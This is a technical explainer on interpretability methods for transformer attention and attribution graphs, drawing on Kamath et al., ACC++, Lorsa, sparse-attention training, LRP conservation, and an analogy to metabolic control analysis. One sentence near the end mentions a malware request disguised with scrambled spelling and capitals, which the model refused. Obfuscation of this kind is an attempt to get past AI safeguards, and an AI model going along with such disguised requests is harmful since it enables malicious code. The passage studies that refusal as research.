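Explaining an attention score is useful only if the head matters for the output. An ordinary attribution graph doesn't show which heads matter, because each edge sums over all the routes between two features. At every layer, a route can stay on the residual stream or go through any one of the heads. For two features ten layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, that makes $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, routes, not counting the different positions they could pass through. The number of routes grows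 exponentially with the number of layers between the features, and cross-layer transcoders don't change this.

Kamath and colleagues get around the problem by placing features at every layer. An edge then spans only one layer, so its effect may pass through several heads in parallel but never through a chain of them. They call each head's share of the edge its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\,(u_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, u_s)\,A^{h}_{ts},$$

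where *s* is the source feature, *t* is the target feature and $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. Leaving out the target activation $a_t$, the two heads in the earlier example of an edge of 0.8 would have loadings of 1.2 and −0.4.

A researcher can use the loadings to find which heads carry an edge between positions, then look up the feature pairs that contribute to those heads' attention.

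But autoencoders, unlike transcoders, leave the original MLPs in place, so edges through MLPs are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these edges may be uninterpretable or very specific to the prompt. They also tried adding features for the attention layers while keeping transcoders for the MLPs, but the reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

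Adding up all the paths in the graph also still misses effects on attention, because the pair terms are measured in units of attention score and appear only in a list beside an edge. The earlier formula for a change in one position's score, $A_j\,\Delta s_j\,(v_j - o)$, could convert them to changes in output. With a weight of 0.75, a value of 1 and an output of 0.75, a term of 0.4 would change the output by about 0.075. This would be the direct effect that freezing the pattern removed.

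### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The simplest test was induction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where the frozen graph showed that Haiku copied "Sally" but not why its heads attended there. The head loadings pointed to a small set of heads, whose scores combined a query for any name with a query for the name of an aunt or uncle. To check this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads' QK circuits read them. The input to the OV circuits was unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Instead, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

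They also examined how "Sally" comes to carry the information that "Aunt" preceded it. The heads responsible had high attention scores mainly because first-name features in the query interacted with features in the key for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". On this prompt, a head that seems to attend to the previous token is therefore partly responding to the title. The researchers didn't analyze the role of position, which probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

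For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, QK attribution supported the hypothesis that "correct answer" features attract the heads' attention. The heads always have some tendency to attend to correct answers, because of the query-side bias, and the tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, alone and while injecting them into option A or C, and report that these experiments validated the mechanism. They couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the rest of the input from other positions.

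The same head turned out to have a broader role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for inspecting attention heads, reports no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which the head is most active. In general, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as a label in a sentiment classification task. Different features mark this content in different contexts. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single function, but they have not described it precisely enough to test.

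Antonyms gave a similar result. Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand", and the frozen graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features. The researchers had suspected that special heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but couldn't explain what triggered them. Using QK attribution, they found a limited set of heads whose scores depended on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made the model much less likely to output "grand", and it began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

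Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku says "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow" it says "No". Kamath and colleagues were surprised to find no clear evidence that the model works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the stated color. In both prompts, features on "banana" fed the features involved in judging the statement. Those source features did not explain why the judgments differed, but the edges were carried by different attention heads in the two prompts.

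The two groups are called concordance heads and discordance heads. Pairing "yellow" in the query with "banana" in the key raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. Pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse. When concordance heads attend to "banana", their OV circuits write features for plausible properties, which lead to "Yes". Discordance heads write features for statements that don't fit, which lead to "No". The comparison takes place in the attention scores, so a graph with frozen attention would show only its result.

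To test this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, possibly because a statement must pass several checks to count as correct but can fail on any one.

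The same heads also appear to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". Query-side features for numbers 5 apart interact with the key-side feature for "5" or "6", and the interaction has opposite signs in the two kinds of head. Here too, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

### What a list of pairs leaves out

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. In the invented example, "Sue" has a score of 5.5. If its only competitor has a score of 3.5, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention. If the competitor also has a score of 5.5, "Sue" gets half, even though its table of pairs is unchanged. A large term, such as a query-side bias that adds 0.6 to every name's score, can also be irrelevant to the choice between names.

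Researchers can compute the pair terms at every position, so they have the information needed to study this competition. However, Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory terms. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still reported that their analysis, which examines one pair of positions at a time, could not detect competition. A head could attend to one kind of content when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads work this way.

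The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. With 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions in which the key doesn't come after the query, so each head has about 200 million terms. Choosing heads by their loadings makes the search manageable, but it could miss a head that matters because it would have attended somewhere else.

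Position can also affect an attention score. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The matrix between two features then depends on the distance between them, and the list of features doesn't explain the effect of that distance. Kamath and colleagues say that the basic method extends to all the common forms of attention they know of, but they don't work through the extension.

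Normalization before the queries and keys is also still linearized, so the table leaves out effects that go through the scale. If the scale at the query position rises by 10%, a gap of 2 between two positions' scores falls to 1.82, and the attention to the higher-scoring position drops from 88% to 86%.

Finally, the pairs describe one prompt and may not reveal the rule the head follows. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The pair terms on individual examples suggested the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

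Still, researchers can use the pairs to choose which experiment to run. Another head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The largest pair term joined an Ivory Coast feature to a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had written at "a" because the text was about a trip to Zambia. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head links a place to something that doesn't belong with it. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which is consistent with this idea.

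### Tracing attention without a dictionary

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the competition directly. Its method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), works on the original model and needs one forward pass, with no replacement model or comparison prompt.

ACC++ takes its directions from the head's own weights instead of a trained dictionary. A singular value decomposition splits the QK matrix into paired directions, one for the query and one for the key. A candidate signal is what one earlier component (a token embedding, a head or an MLP) writes along one of these directions. The method scores each signal by its effect on the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal that raises all the attention scores equally gets no credit. It then removes the highest-scoring signal, recomputes the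 weight, and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold. The method handles rotary embeddings and biases by folding them into the token vectors before the decomposition.

This procedure should also help when attention is saturated, as in the earlier example where two features each add 5 to the gap between two scores. ACC++ uses integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual input, instead of taking the derivative only at the input. With a baseline of zero, each feature would get credit for about 0.25, half of the rise in attention from 0.5 to nearly 1. Repeated removal would also find both features if the threshold were, say, 0.6, because removing only one leaves the attention weight at 0.993.

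Franco and colleagues tested the method on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and compared it with an older version that replaced the softmax with a linear function.

| Model | Nodes, older method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, older method | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
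| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller circuits still account for the attention that the researchers traced. The last column uses a fairly weak criterion for interpretability. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if a judge model accepted the description significantly more often for text with a strong signal than for random text. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest model, failed to meet it.

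The results add detail to the circuit that chooses "Mary" over "John" in GPT-2 Small. One of the name mover heads receives quite different signals depending on the order of the names, which a list of the circuit's heads would not show. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

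If an MLP writes a signal that directs attention, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it. Transcoder graphs handle that part well. The threshold in ACC++ also depends on a rule of thumb, and the method tests whether signals cause the attention, not whether the attention causes the output. Franco and colleagues checked the effect on the output separately by removing some of the signals, which often measurably affected the model's performance.

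*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a few interpretable directions within a head's QK circuit by comparing how queries and keys vary together.

### Replacing the attention layers

One idea is to train interpretable replacements for attention layers, as transcoders are for MLPs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe an early attempt at Anthropic to train a layer with many simple heads to imitate an original attention layer. They found some interpretable heads, including some that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and the layer was hard to train, so they put the approach aside.

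Multi-token transcoders were more successful. Their features move between positions using weighted mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature was restricted to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that some attention behaviors are spread over several heads. If so, explaining one head's score only partly explains an edge. But multi-token transcoders don't show why the heads attend where they do, because they take the attention patterns from the original model.

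Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, computes its own attention patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa layers for two models. The layers for Pythia-160M have about 6,000 heads each, compared with 12 in the original layers, and those for Llama-3.1-8B have about 32,000, compared with 32. Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, and only 64 or 128 heads are active at a time. About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to behavior spread over several original heads. For instance, one Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", a behavior that two original heads share almost equally.

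In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. They scored better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the rest. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama together identified the first number and three others identified the second. One head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, and others respond to certain last digits.

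According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, Lorsa supplies the attention nodes in the site's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace the model's attention and MLP layers.

The feature pairs listed for each node explain the replacement's attention, which may differ from the original's. He et al. trained Lorsa to match only the output of each attention layer, and they found that its QK circuits don't simply copy the original ones. A Lorsa head could therefore write the right vector after attending for a different reason, so mechanistic faithfulness is a problem for attention as well as for MLPs.

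Lorsa has other limits. Groups of 64 or 128 heads share a QK circuit, because giving each head a small one hurt performance. Most of the heads are also inactive. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through queries or keys, as the heads in induction do. Luger and colleagues add that heads with only one output direction split behaviors like copying into many units, when a single unit might describe them better.

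### Training models to attend to fewer positions

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every connection between two positions in every head. When a gate is closed, the head copies nothing along that connection. They trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss close to the original's.

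GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits also became smaller. On a task that involves copying a letter from an earlier sequence, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version.

Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared the attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of the average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads in the sparse model. Working out which heads carried the edges took minutes per graph instead of hours.

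In the sparse model's graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could trace which features shaped the heads' queries and keys. The keys depended mainly on "opposite" and "large" features, and the queries on features for bracketed words. They say this agrees with the results from Haiku, although in Haiku the "opposite" features acted through the queries.

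Sparse attention doesn't remove the competition between positions, because the softmax still includes those with closed gates. A position that contributes nothing can therefore still take weight from the others. The attribution-graph experiments covered only GPT-2, because training transcoders for OLMo-7B would have cost too much. Despite these limitations, Draye and colleagues, who developed the CLT-Forge library, plan to use the approach to add attention to their graphs.

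*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of sparse-attention training. A more serious problem for explaining an existing model is that fine-tuning may change the mechanism, as with the versions of GPT-2 that learned to work without LayerNorm. The change can be large. In an experiment with small models that add two-digit numbers, the ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the positions, while the sparse model attended to the digits it had to add, and then to the carry only when there was one. Both got the right sum, but a clear graph of the sparse model would have been a poor guide to how the ordinary one computed it.

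## What does it prove that attributions add up?

The edges into a feature in an attribution graph add up exactly to the feature's input, so they divide that value into parts. In metabolic control analysis, the control coefficients of all the enzymes add up to one for a flux and to zero for a concentration. This sum instead limits how sensitive a system can be to all its enzymes together. Neither sum proves that the list of causes is complete and correct.

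### Where the sums come from

Both sums follow from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function *f* is homogeneous of degree *k* if multiplying all its inputs by a number λ multiplies its value by $\lambda^k$. For such a function,

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x).$$

Differentiating $f(\lambda x) = \lambda^k f(x)$ with respect to λ and setting λ to 1 gives $\sum_i x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i = k f(x)$, which proves this. Researchers call each term on the left a gradient-times-input attribution. Dividing both sides by $f(x)$ turns the terms into relative responses, which add up to *k*.

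Doubling the amount of every enzyme in a pathway doubles the flux and leaves the concentrations unchanged. The flux therefore has degree one in the enzyme amounts and the concentrations have degree zero, so the flux control coefficients sum to one and the control coefficients for each concentration sum to zero. Liu assumes this scaling only for the rate equations with the concentrations held fixed, and proves that it also holds when they respond. He applies the result to a branched pathway with five enzymes and to a pathway whose end product inhibits the first enzyme. The totals are the same in both, so they don't show which enzymes have the control.

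Attributions can add up and still be wrong. In the two-enzyme pathway, the true flux control coefficients (0.2 and 0.8) and the wrong ones from the half-clamped version (1 and 0) both sum to one, because clamping *S* for one reaction doesn't change how the flux scales with the enzymes.

In a transformer, consider a logit that reads the final residual stream *x* through one normalization step, $y = e \cdot x / s$. The scale *s* is proportional to the length of *x*, so multiplying the whole stream by a number leaves *y* unchanged. The logit therefore has degree zero. If $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are all the vectors that add up to *x*, their gradient attributions add up to zero. With *s* frozen, the logit is linear in *x* and has degree one, so the attributions add up to the logit:

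$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad \sum_i \frac{e \cdot w_i}{s} = y.$$

| Output | Inputs | Degree | Total of the gradient attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | Enzyme amounts | 1 | The flux, so relative responses add up to 1 |
| Concentration | Enzyme amounts | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with the scale free | All contributions to the final residual stream | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with the scale frozen | All contributions to the final residual stream | 1 | The logit |

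Freezing the scale thus changes what the attributions add up to. For the vector (3, 4), it replaces attributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero, with 0.6 and 0. The frozen numbers are easier to read as shares because a total of zero can't be divided into shares. But the zero sum correctly describes the original model, where increasing every contribution by 1% leaves the logit unchanged. The frozen calculation predicts that the logit will also grow by 1%.

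These rules cover all the contributions at one depth but not contributions from different depths, because earlier nodes cause later ones. Suppose an early feature affects a logit only by activating a later feature, which adds 6 to the logit. Both features account for the same 6, so adding their effects counts it twice and gives 12. Enzymes don't raise this problem because the amount of one enzyme doesn't determine the amount of another.

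The zero-sum rule is also exact only for a stream that goes straight into the normalization step. If we scale the stream up by 1% at an earlier layer, the next block still writes the same vector, because it normalizes its input. That vector is then a smaller share of the stream, so the logit can change.

### Attribution methods that conserve the total

Some attribution methods are designed so that their attributions add up. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, treats the output's value as relevance and passes it backward through the network one layer at a time. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, a property called conservation.

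Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, asked whether gradient times input conserves relevance in a transformer, and found that it fails in two places. In LayerNorm, the total before the step equals the total after it multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse and treat it as a defect. It is also what Euler's theorem predicts for a function of degree zero, with ε accounting for the tiny remainder. As a statement about sensitivities, the near-zero total is correct.

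The other failure is in the attention heads. Under a simplifying assumption about averages, the total gains an extra term equal to twice the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that the head copies. Freezing attention patterns removes this covariance from an attribution graph. The factor of two appears because a score is the product of a query and a key, so making both 1% larger makes the score about 2% larger.

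Ali and colleagues restored conservation by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator as constants and then computing gradient times input. Three years later, Ameisen and colleagues held the same quantities constant in their graphs. When the attention weights are constant, the vectors that supply the queries receive no relevance through the head. The total is correct partly because the method excludes them as causes.

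The method did make the attributions more useful. Ali and colleagues started with an empty text, added the words back starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the model's probability for the right class rose. The table shows the results for two sets of movie reviews, where higher scores are better.

| Attribution method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
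| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With attention frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With normalization frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Freezing both normalization and attention gave the best score on all nine datasets, which covered text, images and graphs. On two of them, nearly all of the gain came from freezing normalization, and freezing attention alone made the result on IMDB slightly worse. A frozen attribution can score better than the true derivative here because the test inserts whole words, while a derivative describes the effect of a very small change.

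Plain gradients have also done badly elsewhere. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) studies transformers trained on recordings of brain activity. Its heatmaps ranked the electrodes only marginally better than chance when they averaged gradient times input over many decisions.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) kept the normalization scale frozen but sent relevance through the attention patterns. When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, the method gives half of the relevance to each. The weight's half then continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. The method uses a linear approximation of the softmax, with a constant part that absorbs some of the relevance. The constant is there because a softmax over *N* scores outputs 1/*N* even when all the scores are zero.

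Whether this counts as conservation depends on whether the constant is treated as an input. Achtibat and colleagues treat the constant as an extra neuron and consider its relevance preserved. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, count only the real inputs and say that the softmax step doesn't conserve relevance.

AttnLRP nevertheless scored higher than the method with frozen attention. On LLaMA 2-7B, Achtibat and colleagues deleted words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 10.93 on Wikipedia text and 2.50 on IMDB, while frozen attention scored 7.85 and 1.72. They also asked Mixtral 8x7B questions about short passages. The most relevant word was part of the annotated answer for 96% of the questions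 with AttnLRP and 50% with frozen attention. For Flan-T5-XL the difference was much smaller, at 94% and 91%. If adding up more exactly made attributions more accurate, frozen attention should have scored higher in these tests.

### Different attributions with the same total

The sum of the attributions does not determine how much each input receives. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, using AttnLRP's rule that when two factors are multiplied, each gets half of the product's attribution. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of attributions add up to 24, but they differ even though the two networks compute the same function. Setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the product by 24,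 so the three numbers have equal effects when removed, and those effects add up to 72.

The problem also appears in trained networks. You et al. built two small image classifiers that had the same weights and differed only in the order in which they multiplied the attention matrices. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. The correlation between the attributions and the real effect of removing each pixel was about 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

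They then compared methods on BERT, an older language model, by removing one word at a time and recording the change in the output. On SST, a set of short movie reviews, attributions with frozen attention correlated with these changes at 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients, whose attributions are also designed to add up, correlated at −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB.

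Which method scores higher depends on the test. In experiments by You and colleagues that deleted words cumulatively, AttnLRP beat frozen attention on SST reviews, 0.83 to 0.79, but lost on IMDB, 6.36 to 6.75. Ranking the IMDB words by the measured effect of removing each one gave a score of only 3.14. The effect of removing one word is evidently a poor guide to what happens when many words are missing.

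Newer work hasn't settled which rule is better. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares the two on three models that analyze gene activity in cells. AttnLRP's rule scored higher on two of the models (1.283 vs. 1.198 and 5.140 vs. 4.948), and frozen attention scored higher on the third (1.085 vs. 0.945). In a related model that predicts how cells respond to perturbations, switching rules barely changed the ranking of genes when the attributions came from the same cells (correlation 0.999).

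Researchers have also found other uses for relevance rules. *RelP* (2025) uses them to make attribution patching more faithful in the search for circuits, and holds both the normalization scale and attention constant. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies them to the individual operations that software records for computing derivatives, so researchers don't need to write new rules for every architecture.

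### Influence scores and pruning

An attribution graph contains another sum that holds by design. An edge covers only one step, so Ameisen and colleagues needed a score for how much a node affects the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that each node's inputs add up to one. If *A* is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the influence of every node on every other is

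$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The matrix *A* covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers paths with two edges, and so on. A node's influence score is its entry in the logit's row of *B*. If the graph has several logits, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

This looks like the earlier sum over all paths, $(I - W)^{-1}$, but *W* contains signed effects per unit of change, while *A* contains unsigned shares, which don't show whether inputs cancel. If a feature *F* receives +5 from a source *P* and −4 from a source *Q*, its input is 1. The absolute values add up to 9, so *P* gets a share of 5/9 and *Q* gets 4/9. The shares would be the same if *Q* contributed +4 and the input were 9.

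Now suppose that *F* adds 2 to a logit and another feature, *G*, adds 2 as well.

| Source | Influence on the logit | Signed contribution to the logit | Change in the logit if the source grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.28 | +10 | +0.10 |
| *Q* | 0.22 | −8 | −0.08 |
| *G* | 0.50 | +2 | +0.02 |

The influence scores add up to 1 and the signed contributions add up to the logit, 4. But *G* has the highest influence, and a small change in *P* moves the logit five times as much as the same change in *G*. *P* and *Q* split *F*'s share of 0.5, however large their opposing effects are. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values, which in this example would give *P* the whole 0.5 and *Q* nothing.

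On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that influence scores still predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did.

The pruning algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then recalculates influence in the smaller graph and scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target node's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

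The 80% is a share of influence within the graph, so the total doesn't include effects through attention patterns.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two further scores to measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes, with more weight on more influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logit that comes through paths starting at tokens instead of error nodes.

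For one example prompt, a graph built from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37.

Path length probably explains most of the gap between the reported scores of 0.61 for cross-layer graphs and 0.37 for per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 edges for cross-layer graphs and 3.7 for per-layer ones. If 20% of the input at every step comes from error nodes, a path with 2.3 edges avoids them with probability $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. With 22% from error nodes, the probability for 3.7 edges is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both estimates are close to the reported scores, though they are rough because the path lengths and the scores may come from different prompts.

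Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. In the graph for another acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 when 95% of the influence was kept (236 nodes), 0.70 at the default of 80% (55 nodes), and 0.58 at 70% (27 nodes).

Both scores help identify prompts on which the dictionary fails. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

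A high score means only that the features account for most of the edges in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues calculate both scores from the local replacement model, without intervening on the original model. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct every activation perfectly and score 1 on both, yet the replacement model could still respond differently from the original when a researcher perturbs them. Effects through attention patterns and normalization scales don't lower the scores, so even the graph for the World War II question could score highly on both.

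### What a failed sum can reveal

The attributions in an attribution graph add up by construction, because the error nodes make up any difference between the other nodes' contributions and the total. Since the sum could not have come out wrong, it is not evidence that the graph shows the model's mechanism.

When Ali and colleagues found that relevance didn't add up, they traced the failures to LayerNorm and attention. *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 conference paper, describes another case. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the text, so the totals were wrong and the explanations lost the relevance that belonged to position. Giving positions their own relevance corrects the total by adding a missing contributor. Freezing attention also makes the total come out right, but it does so by preventing relevance from reaching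 the queries.

Researchers can use a summation theorem to detect an omission in the same way if they measure the coefficients independently. Suppose a biochemist slightly changes each known enzyme in a pathway and finds that the flux control coefficients add up to 0.7. Unless the measurements are wrong, the coefficients of the missing steps must add up to 0.3.

The zero-sum rule allows a similar check at a transformer's final normalization. In the two-component example, a researcher who knew only about the first component would measure an attribution of 0.384. The total has to be zero, so something else must contribute −0.384. The frozen calculation assigns 0.6 to the first component, which already equals the output, so the researcher could overlook the second component and the attributions would still add up. A confidence neuron could go unnoticed for the same reason.

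The check can't detect missing contributors whose effects cancel, because the total doesn't change. When the total is wrong, the check doesn't identify what is missing. It also can't detect the error in the half-clamped pathway, where the wrong coefficients still add up to one. The connectivity theorem can, because it also uses elasticities that a biochemist has measured separately. With the half-clamped coefficients, the theorem's sum is 1 × (−4) + 0 × 1 = −4 instead of 0.

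## What does a pruned graph leave out when control is spread over many components?

Pruning an attribution graph to its most influential nodes loses little if a few components determine the output. But when many components share control, each can look dispensable even though the output depends on them together. Biochemists ran into this problem when they tried to speed up metabolic pathways by adding more of one enzyme.

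### Why raising one enzyme rarely helps

One way to measure an enzyme's control coefficient is to inhibit the enzyme in small steps and record how the flux falls. In 1982, Groen and colleagues applied this method to mitochondrial respiration, in which cells use oxygen to release energy from food, and found that several steps shared control. *Metabolic control analysis of respiration in human cancer tissue* uses a later version of the method on tumors. For an inhibitor that binds permanently, the coefficient is

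$$C = -\frac{I_{\max}}{J_0}\,\frac{dJ}{dI},$$

where $J_0$ is the flux without inhibitor, $I_{\max}$ is the dose that inhibits the flux as far as possible, and the slope $dJ/dI$ comes from the very start of the curve. Suppose that the flux is 100 and that 10 units of inhibitor disable the enzyme completely. If the first unit lowers the flux by 2, the coefficient is (10/100) × 2 = 0.2. A tenth of the enzyme is gone, but the flux has fallen by only 2%. Later parts of the curve would give a higher number, because an enzyme gains control as it becomes scarcer.

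Adding enzyme often has even less effect. In *Overproduction of glycolytic enzymes in yeast*, Schaaff, Heinisch and Zimmermann (1989) gave yeast extra copies of the genes for eight enzymes that turn sugar into ethanol. Each enzyme's activity rose 3.7- to 13.9-fold, but the yeast made ethanol no faster. The eight included hexokinase, phosphofructokinase and pyruvate kinase, which catalyze irreversible reactions and were the usual candidates for the rate-limiting step. Raising two enzymes at once, such as pyruvate kinase and phosphofructokinase, didn't speed up ethanol production either.

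The effect of increasing one enzyme can depend on the conditions. According to *Effects of overexpression of phosphofructokinase on glycolysis in the yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, extra phosphofructokinase had no effect on yeast growing without oxygen. With oxygen, it raised flux through glycolysis to the level that yeast normally reaches only without oxygen, while flux through respiration fell.

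The clearest evidence of shared control comes from the five enzymes that yeast uses to make the amino acid tryptophan. In 1992, Niederberger and colleagues raised and lowered the level of each enzyme separately, and the flux through the pathway hardly changed. When they raised all five together by about 23-fold, the flux rose to roughly nine times its normal level.

A simple model explains why the joint change did so much more. Suppose that reaction rates depend linearly on concentrations, as in the earlier two-enzyme pathway. The enzymes then behave like electrical resistors in series, and each enzyme's control coefficient is its share of the total resistance. If a group of enzymes has a combined coefficient of *C*, raising all of them by a factor *f* multiplies the flux by

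$$\frac{J'}{J} = \frac{1}{1 - C + C/f}.$$

The table applies this to five enzymes with a coefficient of 0.2 each.

| Enzymes raised 20-fold | Combined coefficient | Flux compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| Two | 0.4 | 1.6 times |
| Three | 0.6 | 2.3 times |
| Four | 0.8 | 4.2 times |
| All five | 1.0 | 20 times |

Increasing any one enzyme could raise this flux by at most 25%, because the other four still supply 80% of the resistance. Adding the five separate gains would predict slightly more than a doubling. By the same formula, the ninefold rise in yeast implies that the five tryptophan enzymes together had about 93% of the control, although the formula leaves out the feedback inhibition present in the real pathway.

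A later attempt shows that changing enzymes together can also fail. In *The application of the Universal Method to tryptophan biosynthesis in yeast*, Hunt (2002) raised the same five enzymes 20-fold to 60-fold. In some strains, Hunt also raised the enzymes in the pathway that supplies their starting material 2-fold to 5-fold. The total flux to tryptophan and two related amino acids didn't measurably change, though adding the second set of enzymes doubled or tripled the amounts of these amino acids inside the cells. Hunt explains that 97 to 99% of the flux goes into protein, so the cells' need for protein probably limited it, and Hunt hadn't changed protein synthesis.

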